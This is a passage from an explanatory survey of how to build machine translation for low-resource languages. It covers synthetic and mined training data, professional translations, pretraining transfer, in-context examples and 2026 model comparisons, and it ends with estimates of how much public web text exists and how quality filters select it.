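If Gemini can already write passable Odia, a developer can generate the translations with a strong model instead of the weak reverse model. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to translate the English records of the European Parliament into Basque, Scottish Gaelic, Icelandic, Georgian, Macedonian, Somali and Ukrainian. This produced more than 2 million sentence pairs per language, which the team released through SynOPUS, a new public repository for machine-made translation data. Under the same assumptions as before, human translators would charge about $4 million per language.

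Here the machine text is on the target side, as in self-distillation, but it comes from a model that writes much better than the student. A model with 61 million parameters, trained only on the resulting translation pairs, scored 49.5 on ChrF for English to Georgian, compared with 48.3 for NLLB, a Meta translation model with 1.3 billion parameters. Further training on the same pairs improved NLLB by an average of 3 points across the seven languages.

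The benefit depended on how good the existing system was. For OPUS-MT, a family of smaller open translation models, the new data raised scores by 10.5 points for Scottish Gaelic and 7.5 for Georgian, but lowered them by 2.5 for Macedonian and 3.2 for Ukrainian. Yet native speakers had rated the Macedonian and Ukrainian translations best, with over 92% of the sampled sentences scoring at least 80 out of 100. About 40% of the Georgian sample scored below 40, though only one person rated it. So the new data helped where little else existed, even when the translations were poor, but lowered scores where the system had already learned from plenty of real text. The drops may be partly due to the new data's parliamentary language, since the test covered other subjects.

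A language model's typical error is fluent text unrelated to the source. In roughly 9,000 Georgian and 4,000 Ukrainian cases, GPT-4o wrote something like a statement that its training data ended in October 2023 instead of translating the sentence. Such lines are grammatical and in the right language, so a language filter won't catch them. De Gibert and colleagues removed every line containing "2023", which presumably removed some genuine translations too.

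A stronger model can also generate the source side of the training pairs, with human text as the target. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?*, had larger models translate 621,033 Luxembourgish sentences into English, then trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to translate in both directions. For translation into Luxembourgish, this is back-translation that uses an existing larger model for the reverse direction. Scores on a variant of BLEU rose from around 30 to between 38 and 40. Human checkers marked 92% of a sample of GPT-4o's English translations as fully correct.

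Student models trained on translations from a larger NLLB model scored 5 to 15 points lower than those trained on GPT-4o's, and they inherited NLLB's tendency to stop suddenly. Using machine text as a target carries this risk because the students are trained to write the teacher's English.

Either approach requires a teacher model that can already handle the language. De Gibert and colleagues chose their seven languages after a pilot test of GPT-4o on 39 languages, so their results provide little evidence about languages that large models handle poorly.

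### Searching the web for translations

Researchers can mine the web for existing translations. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using the same scheme for every language, and pairs sentences whose numbers are close. Mining can produce billions of pairs and takes only computing time. But it can't find translations that nobody has published, and the program must have learned the language well enough to represent its sentences. *Small Data, Big Impact* (Maillard, Gao and colleagues, 2023) notes that mining has worked for some low-resource languages but can be of limited use for those with the least data.

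The typical errors in mined text are paired sentences that are similar but aren't translations of each other, and text in the wrong language, which Khamis found in the mined WikiMatrix collection. The target side may also be machine translation that someone posted online, rather than human writing.

Mined pairs are still good training data for languages with a reasonable presence online. De Gibert and colleagues trained the same small model on HPLT, a corpus mined from web archives, and on GPT-4o's translations.

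| ChrF, from English into | GPT-4o's translations | Web-mined pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.2 |
| Icelandic | 49.9 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| Macedonian | 57.7 | 62.1 | 62.9 |

The mined pairs were better for all three languages, and combining the two sources was better still. The sources cover different material, so each can fill some of the other's gaps.

### Word lists

A bilingual word list is much cheaper than translated sentences. In *GATITOS*, Jones, Caswell and colleagues (2023) created a list of about 4,000 English entries, nearly all single words, translated into 170 languages. The entries include common words, numbers, days of the week and a few short sentences. At $0.10 a word, a list of this length would cost roughly $500 per language.

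Researchers tested an early version of a new list of translated words with 24 languages, using a 475-million-parameter translation model trained on web text in about 200 languages. The simplest method was to treat each word and its translation as a very short sentence pair. Training on these pairs, along with entries from Panlex, a much larger public dictionary, raised the ChrF score by 5.1 points in languages that had the new list but no parallel data. In languages with a little parallel data, the gain was 1.8 points.

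A second method swapped some words in an ordinary sentence for their dictionary translations and trained the model to recover the original. Like back-translation, it pairs a flawed input with a human-written target. With both methods, scores for the first group of languages rose by 7.0 points.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the small, clean list, which still gave a gain of 4.9 points without Panlex's 66 million word pairs from thousands of dictionaries. Jones and colleagues then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on ten times the data. The word pairs now slightly lowered translation quality on average across all languages without parallel data, including those that had only Panlex entries. They still added 2.2 points for languages covered by the clean list. The better model had evidently learned much of the vocabulary without a dictionary, so the word pairs helped it less and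 wrong entries could do more harm.

A word list can't show how words change form or fit together in a sentence, and real translations helped the model far more. Across the 24 languages, the average score was 24.4 with word pairs, 33.6 with trusted parallel text, 34.2 with both and 21.1 with neither.

### A few thousand professional translations

Maillard and colleagues hired professionals to translate 6,193 sentences from English Wikipedia into 39 low-resource languages. The sentences came from articles on a wide range of subjects, and the translators were native speakers with at least two years of professional experience. They earned $25.80 an hour on average and usually translated 200 to 250 words an hour, or $0.10 to $0.13 a word. If the sentences average 20 words, translating them all into one language takes 500 to 600 hours and costs $13,000 to $16,000, plus quality checks and other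 expenses.

For the 27 languages with almost no earlier data, a model trained from scratch scored 12.6 on ChrF++ when translating from English with 1,000 pairs, 19.9 with 3,000 and 22.9 with all 6,193, which still means poor translations. Another 12 languages had an average of about 12,000 existing pairs each, but those pairs helped very little. Adding 1,000 professional translations raised the average score from 12.9 to 19.0. With all 6,193 included, deleting all the older pairs lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

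The team then tested whether better methods would make the professional translations unnecessary. They trained larger models on groups of related languages and added up to 2 million back-translated sentences per language and direction. The table gives average ChrF++ scores for the low-resource languages.

| Languages and direction | Existing pairs | With back-translation | With professional pairs | With both |
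|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six related to Italian, from English | 31.8 | 40.7 | 45.8 | 49.1 |
| Six related to Italian, into English | 42.9 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| Four related to Hindi, from English | 24.7 | 34.5 | 37.5 | 38.7 |
| Four related to Hindi, into English | 36.2 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 53.4 |

In three of the four rows, about 6,000 professionally translated pairs helped more than hundreds of thousands or millions of back-translated ones, and in the fourth they helped about as much.

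Quality and variety probably help explain why so few sentences can matter so much. A large noisy corpus tends to repeat its mistakes. If it consistently gives the wrong word or mislabels a neighbouring language, a bigger sample reinforces the error. Clean pairs contain information that the noisy ones lack. Existing pairs for small languages also often come from narrow sources such as software menus, while these sentences covered history, geography, philosophy and many other subjects.

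Clean pairs also improve the reverse model, which then produces better back-translations. In the bottom row of the table, back-translation and professional pairs added about 10 points each when used alone and 17 when used together, so neither replaced the other.

However, the test probably favoured the professional translations. FLORES-200 consists of text from Wikipedia's sister sites, and the translators followed guidelines written to match the test's spelling, script and dialect. Some of the gain may come from learning these useful conventions rather than from translating better. The advantage of the professional translations also shrank as the methods improved. From English into the languages related to Hindi, the professional pairs added 12.9 points without back-translation and only 4.2 with it.

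When professionals translate sentences from English Wikipedia, the resulting text has the plain style of a translation and covers the topics that English Wikipedia covers. Back-translation starts from sentences written by speakers of the low-resource language, so it can supply some of the natural style and local subject matter that commissioned translations lack.

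## How far can a large pretrained model make up for missing translation data?

A developer can start from a model that needs fewer sentence pairs instead of collecting more. Developers first train such a model on a large amount of general text (pretraining), then continue training it on a small dataset for one task (fine-tuning). Transfer is the improvement that carries over from pretraining. For example, pretraining on a lot of Turkish text gives a model much of what it needs for Tatar, a related language.

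With pretraining, as in the speech recognition experiments, a larger model can be the better choice even when the task's own dataset is tiny.

### How much data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They pretrained models on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They then estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted

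D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Suppose a developer has 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel.

| Parameters | Python available (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 300,000 | 59 million |
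| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million |
| 40 million | 3 million | 216 million |

Models trained from scratch on very small datasets stopped improving as they grew. With pretraining, using ten times as many parameters multiplies the effective data by 2.4, while using ten times as much Python code multiplies it by only 1.5. A developer with a 40-million-parameter model would therefore need about 130 times as much code to match, through extra code alone, the gain from a model ten times as large.

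In the general scaling law, a fixed amount of data, D, sets a floor on the loss. If effective data replaces D, that floor keeps falling as the model grows. Hernandez and colleagues proposed a combined formula like this but couldn't establish it, because the formula they built on, for models trained from scratch, fitted their Python models poorly.

The transfer formula is only approximate. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data, pretraining is worth about 1,000 times that data according to the team's chart, but about 470 times according to the formula. The advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows, falling to about 11 times at 30 million characters of Python by the same formula. With very large datasets, pretraining made the smallest models worse. The comparison leaves out the cost of pretraining, which is reasonable for a developer who can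 download a model pretrained by someone else.

The constants may be quite different for transfer into a new human language. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes experiments on bilingual language models that also suggested a multiplicative law, in which enlarging the model helped more than adding pretraining data. But a developer can't tell from those experiments what to expect for Tatar or Odia.

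### Does the model need to have seen the language?

An early test on translation used mBART, a model pretrained to reconstruct web text in about 50 languages. *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Lee, Thillainathan and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned it on ten languages, six of which were in its pretraining data, and compared it with models trained from scratch.

For languages in its pretraining data, mBART needed between a tenth and a quarter as much translation data as a model trained from scratch. The reduction was larger in one test on Afrikaans. After fine-tuning on 1,000 sentence pairs, mBART scored 18.9 BLEU translating from English on a general test set, close to the 19.2 of a model trained from scratch on 100,000 pairs from the same source. This is probably near the best case, because Afrikaans is closely related to English and Dutch.

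For the four languages missing from mBART's pretraining data (Irish, Yoruba, Assamese and Kannada), scores were often below 3 BLEU, which is useless in practice. Even with 100,000 web-mined pairs, English-to-Kannada translation reached only 1.2. After training on 50,000 pairs from religious publications, a Yoruba model scored 20.1 on text from the same publications but 3.8 on general text.

Transfer therefore favoured languages that already had a lot of text online. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but this pattern recurs in nearly all later work.

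### When does other training data get in the way?

Although transfer is useful, Iyer, Malik and colleagues (2024) found in *Quality or Quantity?* that fine-tuning a model on a wide mixture of tasks and languages usually makes translation worse when data for the language is scarce.

Researchers adapted models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to translate from Spanish into 11 Indigenous languages of the Americas, and from English into four languages of north-east India. With five examples in its prompt and no further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 3.9 on ChrF++ for the American languages. Continued pretraining on text and sentence pairs, then fine-tuning on 500,000 translations, raised this to 17.2. A 2-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached only 10.1. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the whole difference.

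Sentence pairs remained essential. Earlier work on well-resourced languages had found that fine-tuning stops helping after 20,000 to 30,000 examples, because the model has already learned the languages in pretraining and only has to learn the task. Here, quality was still rising at about 1 million examples for the American languages and at 5 million for the Indian ones, because the model was still learning the languages.

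The team then changed what was in the fine-tuning set, keeping its total size at 500,000 examples except where one half was used twice.

| Fine-tuning data | ChrF++ |
|---|---|
| 500,000 translations from Spanish into the target languages | 17.2 |
| 250,000 of these, used twice | 17.2 |
| 250,000 of these and 250,000 Spanish–English translations | 15.7 |
| 250,000 of these and 250,000 general instructions in Spanish | 15.7 |
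| Equal shares translated from Spanish, English and Portuguese | 14.3 |

Researchers call this interference, when training on one thing makes the model worse at another. The added data was itself harmful, since scores were higher when the team left it out and trained on the smaller set that remained. For the Indian languages, even general instructions written in Assamese and Manipuri, two of the target languages, lowered the score from 29.6 to 26.9. English instructions lowered it less, to 28.0.

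Adding training data from other American languages did help. A single model trained on all 11 languages averaged 18.7, against 14.5 for separate models for each language. The eight languages with the least data gained about 6 points, and the three with the most lost about 1. Languages with little data therefore seem to benefit from joint training, as long as the added data is also translation into similar languages.

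The best system from this work scored 20.9 after five passes over the full set of translations. The record was 26.7, held by a specialised translation model trained from scratch. At least in 2024, a general model with several billion parameters did not beat a well-designed specialised model on these languages.

### Can a small specialised model beat a large general one?

Meta has since tried specialisation on a much larger scale. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of translation models that covers more than 1,600 languages.

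Bible translations made up a large part of the data, with around 600 million sentences in about 1,600 languages. The Bible is the only sizeable parallel text many languages have, but its style is old and formal and its subject matter is narrow. The team also used dictionaries, existing translation collections, web pages and PDFs in over 2,000 languages, and about 135 million back-translated sentences. They commissioned new translations for extremely low-resource languages.

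Meta built two designs on top of Llama 3. OMT-LLaMA, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, works like an ordinary language model, taking the source sentence and continuing with the translation. The team continued pretraining it on the multilingual data, then fine-tuned it for translation. OMT-NLLB, with 3 billion parameters, has a separate encoder that converts sentences from any language into a shared representation of meaning. Its decoder can produce text in only about 250 languages, compared with around 1,000 for OMT-LLaMA.

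The table compares their ChrF++ scores with those of general models on BOUQuET, a new test set covering 275 languages. A "low-resource" language here has between 40,000 and 1 million sentence pairs.

| Model | Low-resource, into English | Low-resource, from English | Under 1,000 pairs, into English | Under 1,000 pairs, from English | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA, 8 billion | 38.7 | 30.8 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 36.7 |
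| OMT-NLLB, 3 billion | 37.4 | 27.3 | 23.2 | 11.5 | 36.6 |
| OMT-LLaMA, 1 billion | 34.7 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 12.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 33.6 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 13.4 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 33.3 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 14.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 27.5 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 8.2 | 25.6 |

Alastruey and colleagues concluded that their specialised models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, match or exceed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This is true of the overall averages, though only just for the 1-billion-parameter model. That model does better than Llama 3 on languages with between 40,000 and 50 million pairs, but worse on the scarcest languages and on the best-resourced ones, where Llama 3 had plenty of text to learn from. For languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs, Llama 3 outperforms all of the specialised models, probably because broad knowledge from pretraining helps more when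 there is almost no data to specialise on.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the comparison included only models whose weights anyone can download. GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025, does better than Llama 3 and beats the smallest specialised model overall. So the result shows that specialisation can make up for a seventyfold difference in size between models with a common origin, but not that a small specialist would beat the best general models of late 2026.

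### Why is writing a language harder than reading it?

A model can translate an unfamiliar language into fluent English by recognizing names, borrowed words and resemblances to related languages. Translating into that language is harder because the model has to produce the right words with the right endings, and using those of a close relative instead is an error.

The Omnilingual MT team measured both abilities in 1,560 languages, using a part of the Bible held out of training. They estimated that OMT-LLaMA could translate from 440 of these languages well enough to convey the core meaning of most sentences, compared with 221 for Meta's older NLLB-200. But all the models reached a "good" level for only about 130 languages, so most of the progress was in raising useless translations to passable ones.

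The general-purpose and older models did no better than chance when translating into languages beyond the easiest 300 to 400, and they often answered in the wrong language. The new models stayed above chance for about 1,200 languages. But beating chance is a weak standard, and the test favoured models that had trained on the rest of the Bible. Automatic scores also can't show whether a translation into one of these languages is grammatical.

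Human ratings are more informative. Bilingual raters scored translations by OMT-LLaMA and the strongest competitor from 1 to 5 in 57 language directions. The competitors averaged 2.7 when translating from a low-resource language into a better-resourced one, and 1.6 in the opposite direction. OMT-LLaMA scored 3.3 and 3.0. The languages differed between the two groups, so the gap between directions isn't exact, but specialised training appears to have closed most of it. A score of 3 is still well short of the 4 that the team considers really good.

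### Can examples in the prompt replace training?

A developer can also put translated sentences in the model's prompt instead of updating its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it lets the developer change the examples for each sentence to be translated. Recent models accept prompts of a million tokens, which is enough to hold all the sentence pairs available for many languages.

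*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, with between 128 and about 1 million tokens of examples in the prompt. Quality rose at first, by an average of about 4 points on the 100-point ChrF++ scale, and levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Past about half of the maximum length, quality fell, and in some cases one of the models did worse than it had with no examples. That model's answers also grew much longer, a sign that it was no longer following the task.

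The kind of text also mattered, with sentence pairs working best and plain web text in the target language worst. Instructions with answers, written only in Javanese or Sundanese, did about as well as at least one of the two sets of sentence pairs. This is useful for a language with little parallel data, but these instructions came from Google Translate, so producing them still required a system that could translate into the language.

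Salim and colleagues took their examples either in order or at random, and the choice made no difference. Choosing relevant examples is a better use of the space in the prompt. Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages*, used a search program to find the stored pairs that shared the most distinctive words with each new sentence. They put 20 to 80 of these pairs, plus 10 to 49 other examples, in the prompt for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they did not fine-tune.

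The table shows the five languages with the least data in the competition the team entered. The team tuned the system on sentences held back from its own data before the competition test.

| English into | Pairs available | ChrF++ on the team's own data | ChrF++ on the competition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 114,410 | 72.1 | 48.2 |
| Nagamese | 10,169 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Tagin | 4,421 | 43.3 | 24.1 |
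| Kokborok | 2,102 | 51.6 | 33.7 |
| Karbi | 899 | 44.8 | 33.9 |

By this measure, the system was the best in the competition for Nagamese and Karbi, even though it had only 899 sentence pairs for Karbi. But four of the five scores were 11 to 24 points lower on the competition test than on held-back sentences. Sentences held back from a small collection tend to resemble the rest of it, so the search finds close matches for them that it won't find for new text. A developer who tests only on such sentences will greatly overestimate how well the system will do in use.

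Retrieval also works alongside fine-tuning. Alastruey and colleagues tried both on 20 of the hardest languages for OMT-LLaMA. For translation into English, retrieved examples raised the model's score from 29.9 to 36.2, while fine-tuning lowered it slightly. For translation from English, fine-tuning raised the score from 24.1 to 28.9, and retrieval raised it to 26.8. A few relevant translations may be enough for the model to work out what a sentence means, but producing new sentences in these languages seems to require training.

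### How good are the strongest general models in 2026?

The broadest recent comparison is *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), from the translation company RWS. It tested 53 general models released up to June 2026, including Claude Fable 5. Each model translated 100 difficult English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three other models scored how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 1 to 5.

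Four strong models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, averaged between 4.33 and 4.51, but their scores dropped steeply for small languages. Quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. English makes up 41% of the archive and Fijian about 0.0001%. The quality gap for small languages has been shrinking with each round of new models.

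Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that a round trip can hide bad translations. The same model translates in both directions, so it might write bad Fijian and still recover the original meaning. A second test gives some reason to worry about this. Linguists wrote sentences to test grammar specific to a language, and kept those that were hardest for models. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 at spotting the ungrammatical sentences. The sentences were chosen to be hard, but the models mostly erred by accepting bad text.

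General models now also do well against older specialised ones. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge translations into 40 languages. It rated GPT-5.2's translations better than those of NLLB-200 in 95% of cases, and even the small GPT-5.4-nano's better in 85%. These figures are probably too high, because the judge came from the same developer as the GPT models and model judges are unreliable in low-resource languages. Even so, they are strong evidence against the idea that translation is best left to specialised models.

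A model's average score across many languages is a poor guide to how well it translates any particular one, and so is its score on another low-resource language. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) tested somewhat older models on two West African languages. GPT-4o Mini was the best at Hausa, where human raters gave it 4.46 out of 5, but it scored only about 1 on Fongbe. The best model for Fongbe, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 2.20 on that language.

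In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for the cause in models' vocabularies. They tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and measured what fraction of each model's possible tokens appeared in a sample of each language. For one small Qwen model, 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of about 152,000 tokens, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low fractions in nearly every model, and translation scores were lower for pairs that included them. Scores also tended to be lower when the two languages differed more in grammar.

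The fraction is a rough substitute for how much text in a language the model was trained on, which developers rarely disclose. In one model whose training data is public, Gujarati had a higher fraction than Tamil but only about a seventh as much text. The study also shows only correlations, so a bigger vocabulary for Khmer wouldn't necessarily improve Khmer translation.

Using more computation when translating may compensate a little for missing data. Models that reason before answering wrote longer reasoning when the target language made up a small share of the data. For the Qwen models, language pairs with longer reasoning also gained more in quality, but for DeepSeek's largest model they gained less. Burkert and colleagues tested newer models and found that turning on reasoning reliably improved translation.

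### When is a larger model worth having?

Size helps a general model that has seen at least some of the language. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3's score from English into low-resource languages from 13.1 to 23.7. Much of the benefit comes from better use of scattered text that a small model barely learns from. The transfer formula describes this situation, which probably explains Gemini 3 Pro's success with Tatar.

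Once a model has had broad training in translation, making it larger helps less. OMT-LLaMA's overall score rose from 33.5 to 36.2 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but only to 36.7 at 8 billion. For a developer with tens of thousands of sentence pairs or more, a specialised model of a few billion parameters is a sensible choice, particularly if it has to run cheaply. Starting from a model that has already learned many languages is better than specialising a general model at the last step. On the 20 hard languages, OMT-LLaMA scored 24.1 from English without fine-tuning or retrieval, while an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 20.1 with both.

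Neither approach helps much with most languages that have fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs. None of the 16 systems on BOUQuET averaged above 24.9 into English or 14.3 from English for this group. Human raters mostly gave both OMT-LLaMA and its competitor the lowest possible score for translation from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico. A few languages in the group translate well anyway because they closely resemble a language with plenty of data. For the others, someone still has to produce the first few thousand translations.

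## How much public human-written text exists?

Unlike most of the world's languages, English is not yet short of text, but general-purpose models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and how long their datasets can keep growing depends on how much people have written and put online. The most cited estimate, from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They estimated how much text the public web contains, then adjusted for quality and for repeated use in training.

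### Counting web pages

The first method starts from Google's index, the set of pages its search engine can return. To estimate the index's size, Villalobos and colleagues picked 100 words, from very common to rare, and measured the share of pages containing each word in RefinedWeb, a large collection of clean web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on 1% of RefinedWeb pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

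The 100 words gave very different answers. The median was 250 billion pages, the mean was 330 billion, and the 95% interval ran from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. With 7,000 bytes of text per page (a byte is about one character of English) and 4 bytes per token, the median gives

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own median for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range of plausible values. The range for the number of pages is lopsided, since its top is nearly five times the median and its bottom is two and a half times smaller. A smooth curve over that range has its midpoint near 350 billion pages, which probably explains why the simulated token figure is higher. The difference is small compared with the width of the token range.

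The Common Crawl archive, where most developers start, has about 75 billion unique web addresses. The same calculation puts its size at an estimated 130 trillion tokens. Anyone can download this text, so we can be surest about this part of the stock.

The count of pages in Google's index could be too high, because the team used Google's search API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. The estimate could also be too low. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but English made up only 20% of web content in one survey. If the survey is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as the team estimated. Google's index also hasn't grown steadily over the past decade, although the number of internet users has. Pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, Google may be limiting the size of its index, or both Google and Common Crawl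 may be missing growth outside the West.

The method also assumes that pages in Common Crawl resemble the rest of the web, because RefinedWeb was built from Common Crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Each monthly crawl fetches only 2 to 3 billion addresses. The paper modelled the crawls as repeated random draws from a changing web, but no single set of values could explain both the overlap between crawls and the rate at which new sites appeared. A model with a stable core of sites that every crawl revisits, plus a changing remainder, fitted better. Core sites are therefore over-represented in any one crawl, and word frequencies measured on them may not hold elsewhere.

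### Counting the people who write

The second method estimates the amount of text from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the world's population by the share of people online in each year, added up the years of internet use, and multiplied the total by the amount of text a user produces in a year. In the 2022 version of the paper, they assumed 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year (five ten-word messages a day come to almost 20,000), and estimated a total of about 2,000 trillion words, or 2,500 trillion tokens.

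The 2024 figure for the whole web is 3,100 trillion tokens, six times the size of the indexed web. It includes text on closed platforms, and developers can't collect most of that text.

The team checked the growth model against Reddit, where it fitted the monthly number of posts better than either a plain exponential curve or a plain S-curve. This supports the shape of the growth but provides little evidence about how much each person writes. As another check, the team scaled up from single platforms according to their share of web traffic. This gave 140 trillion tokens starting from Reddit and 3,000 trillion starting from Facebook, so the whole-web figure is only a rough guide.

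### From raw text to an effective stock

Much of the indexed web is spam, menus, product listings and copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, once they have removed duplicates, without making their models much worse. The second adjustment is for repetition. A model can learn more from a second or third pass over the same text, and the team allowed for a gain of up to five times. Taking 20% and a threefold gain, which are near the middle of the two ranges,

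510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens

By this arithmetic, about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens in the headline figure are unique tokens of good text, and the rest come from repetition.

The 10–40% applies to text without duplicates, but the 510 trillion may include duplicates, because it comes from a count of pages and different pages can carry the same text. The amount of duplication varies a lot between collections. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed German text that began with 305 billion tokens. Quality filtering cut it to 163 billion, and removing duplicates took away only another 9 billion. Web crawls are much more repetitive. FineWeb, a filtered collection of English pages from Common Crawl, had 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Removing all duplicates would leave only 3 to 4 trillion, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training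 data is there in the limit* (2024), a blog post that estimates the supply source by source. Much of that duplication probably comes from the crawler returning to the same pages month after month.

### Why was the 2022 estimate so much lower?

The same group had published a far smaller figure two years earlier. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words, or roughly 10 trillion tokens. They projected that developers would exhaust it in 2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025.

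Villalobos and colleagues based that number on the makeup of training sets that developers were then using. In three well-known sets, about half of the text came from the web, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated that the world had 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words in digital books, 0.6 to 1 trillion in papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in public code. They then assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, as they did in existing ones, and scaled up to get the total.

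This capped web text at a fixed multiple of the amount of books, papers and code. The estimate measured how far developers could scale up the data mixtures of the time, and would have been about the same if the web had contained ten times as much good writing.

Villalobos and colleagues cite two findings from 2023 that raised their estimate. The RefinedWeb paper showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, so the old proportions were unnecessary. This raised the estimate about fivefold. Other researchers found that models could train on the same text for several epochs with little loss of quality, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, the findings raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

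Stanford's AI Index repeated the old date in April 2024, even though the method behind it had been replaced, and the press reported that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. But Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the study's leader did not expect companies to feel a real shortage before the end of the decade.

### What counts as high quality?

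The 2022 paper treated text as high quality if it had already passed some human filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or readers' votes on a forum. That definition no longer works once ordinary web pages count too, and developers now rely mostly on software to judge quality.

They usually begin with simple rules, such as dropping pages that are very short or full of symbols. Many then use a classifier, a small model that gives each page a score. To build one, a developer:

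1. Chooses a reference set of text that seems good, such as Wikipedia articles or clear answers to questions.
2. Trains the classifier to tell this text apart from ordinary web pages.
3. Scores every page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set.
4. Keeps the pages with the highest scores, for example the top 10%.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied what such a filter selects. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with several reference sets and levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions, but it often made the models worse at predicting the reference text. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters left models worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

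This happens because a page scores well if it is much more likely to appear in the reference set than on the ordinary web. The classifier therefore favours pages that are unlike ordinary web pages, whether or not they are typical of the reference set. The filter works mainly by removing bad text.

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on the cleaner of two datasets should do better than one trained on the other, even on the dirtier text. This held for datasets the team made by mixing clean and damaged documents, but not for datasets ranked by a classifier, which suggests that the classifier's scores largely reflect style and subject matter.

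Quality classifiers also rate the same sites differently. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, applied ten of them to about 3 million pages from Common Crawl. The classifier behind the DCLM dataset gave the typical English site a score of 0.0005 and the typical non-English site 0.29. One from the Nemotron-CC dataset scored English sites higher, at 0.49 versus 0.37. Ostendorff then compared several of these scores with the share of each site's pages that a separate filter, GneissWeb, had kept. The correlation was about 0.5 for Nemotron's scores, 0.29 for FineWeb-Edu's and −0.06, essentially zero, for DCLM's.

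The choice of classifier affects the finished model. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), a filter based on DCLM's reference text improved results on French tests, while one based on textbook-like pages did no better than no filter.

There is also no correct share of pages to keep. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes experiments that kept the top 10% or 20% of web text in several languages and trained each model on 103 billion tokens. So little Arabic remained that the researchers had to use it ten times at the 10% level and five times at 20%. A developer with a small compute budget can be that strict, but one who needs 50 trillion tokens has to accept worse pages. The assumed range of 10–40% therefore reflects what developers will accept, and it could widen if text became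 scarce.

### How far does the estimate move?

The table starts from the calculation above and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Effective stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 510 trillion raw tokens, 20% kept, threefold gain from repetition | 306 |
| Raw text at the bottom of its range (130 trillion, the same as Common Crawl alone) | 78 |
| Raw text at the top of its range (2,100 trillion) | 1,260 |
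| 10% kept | 153 |
| 40% kept | 612 |
| No gain from repetition | 102 |
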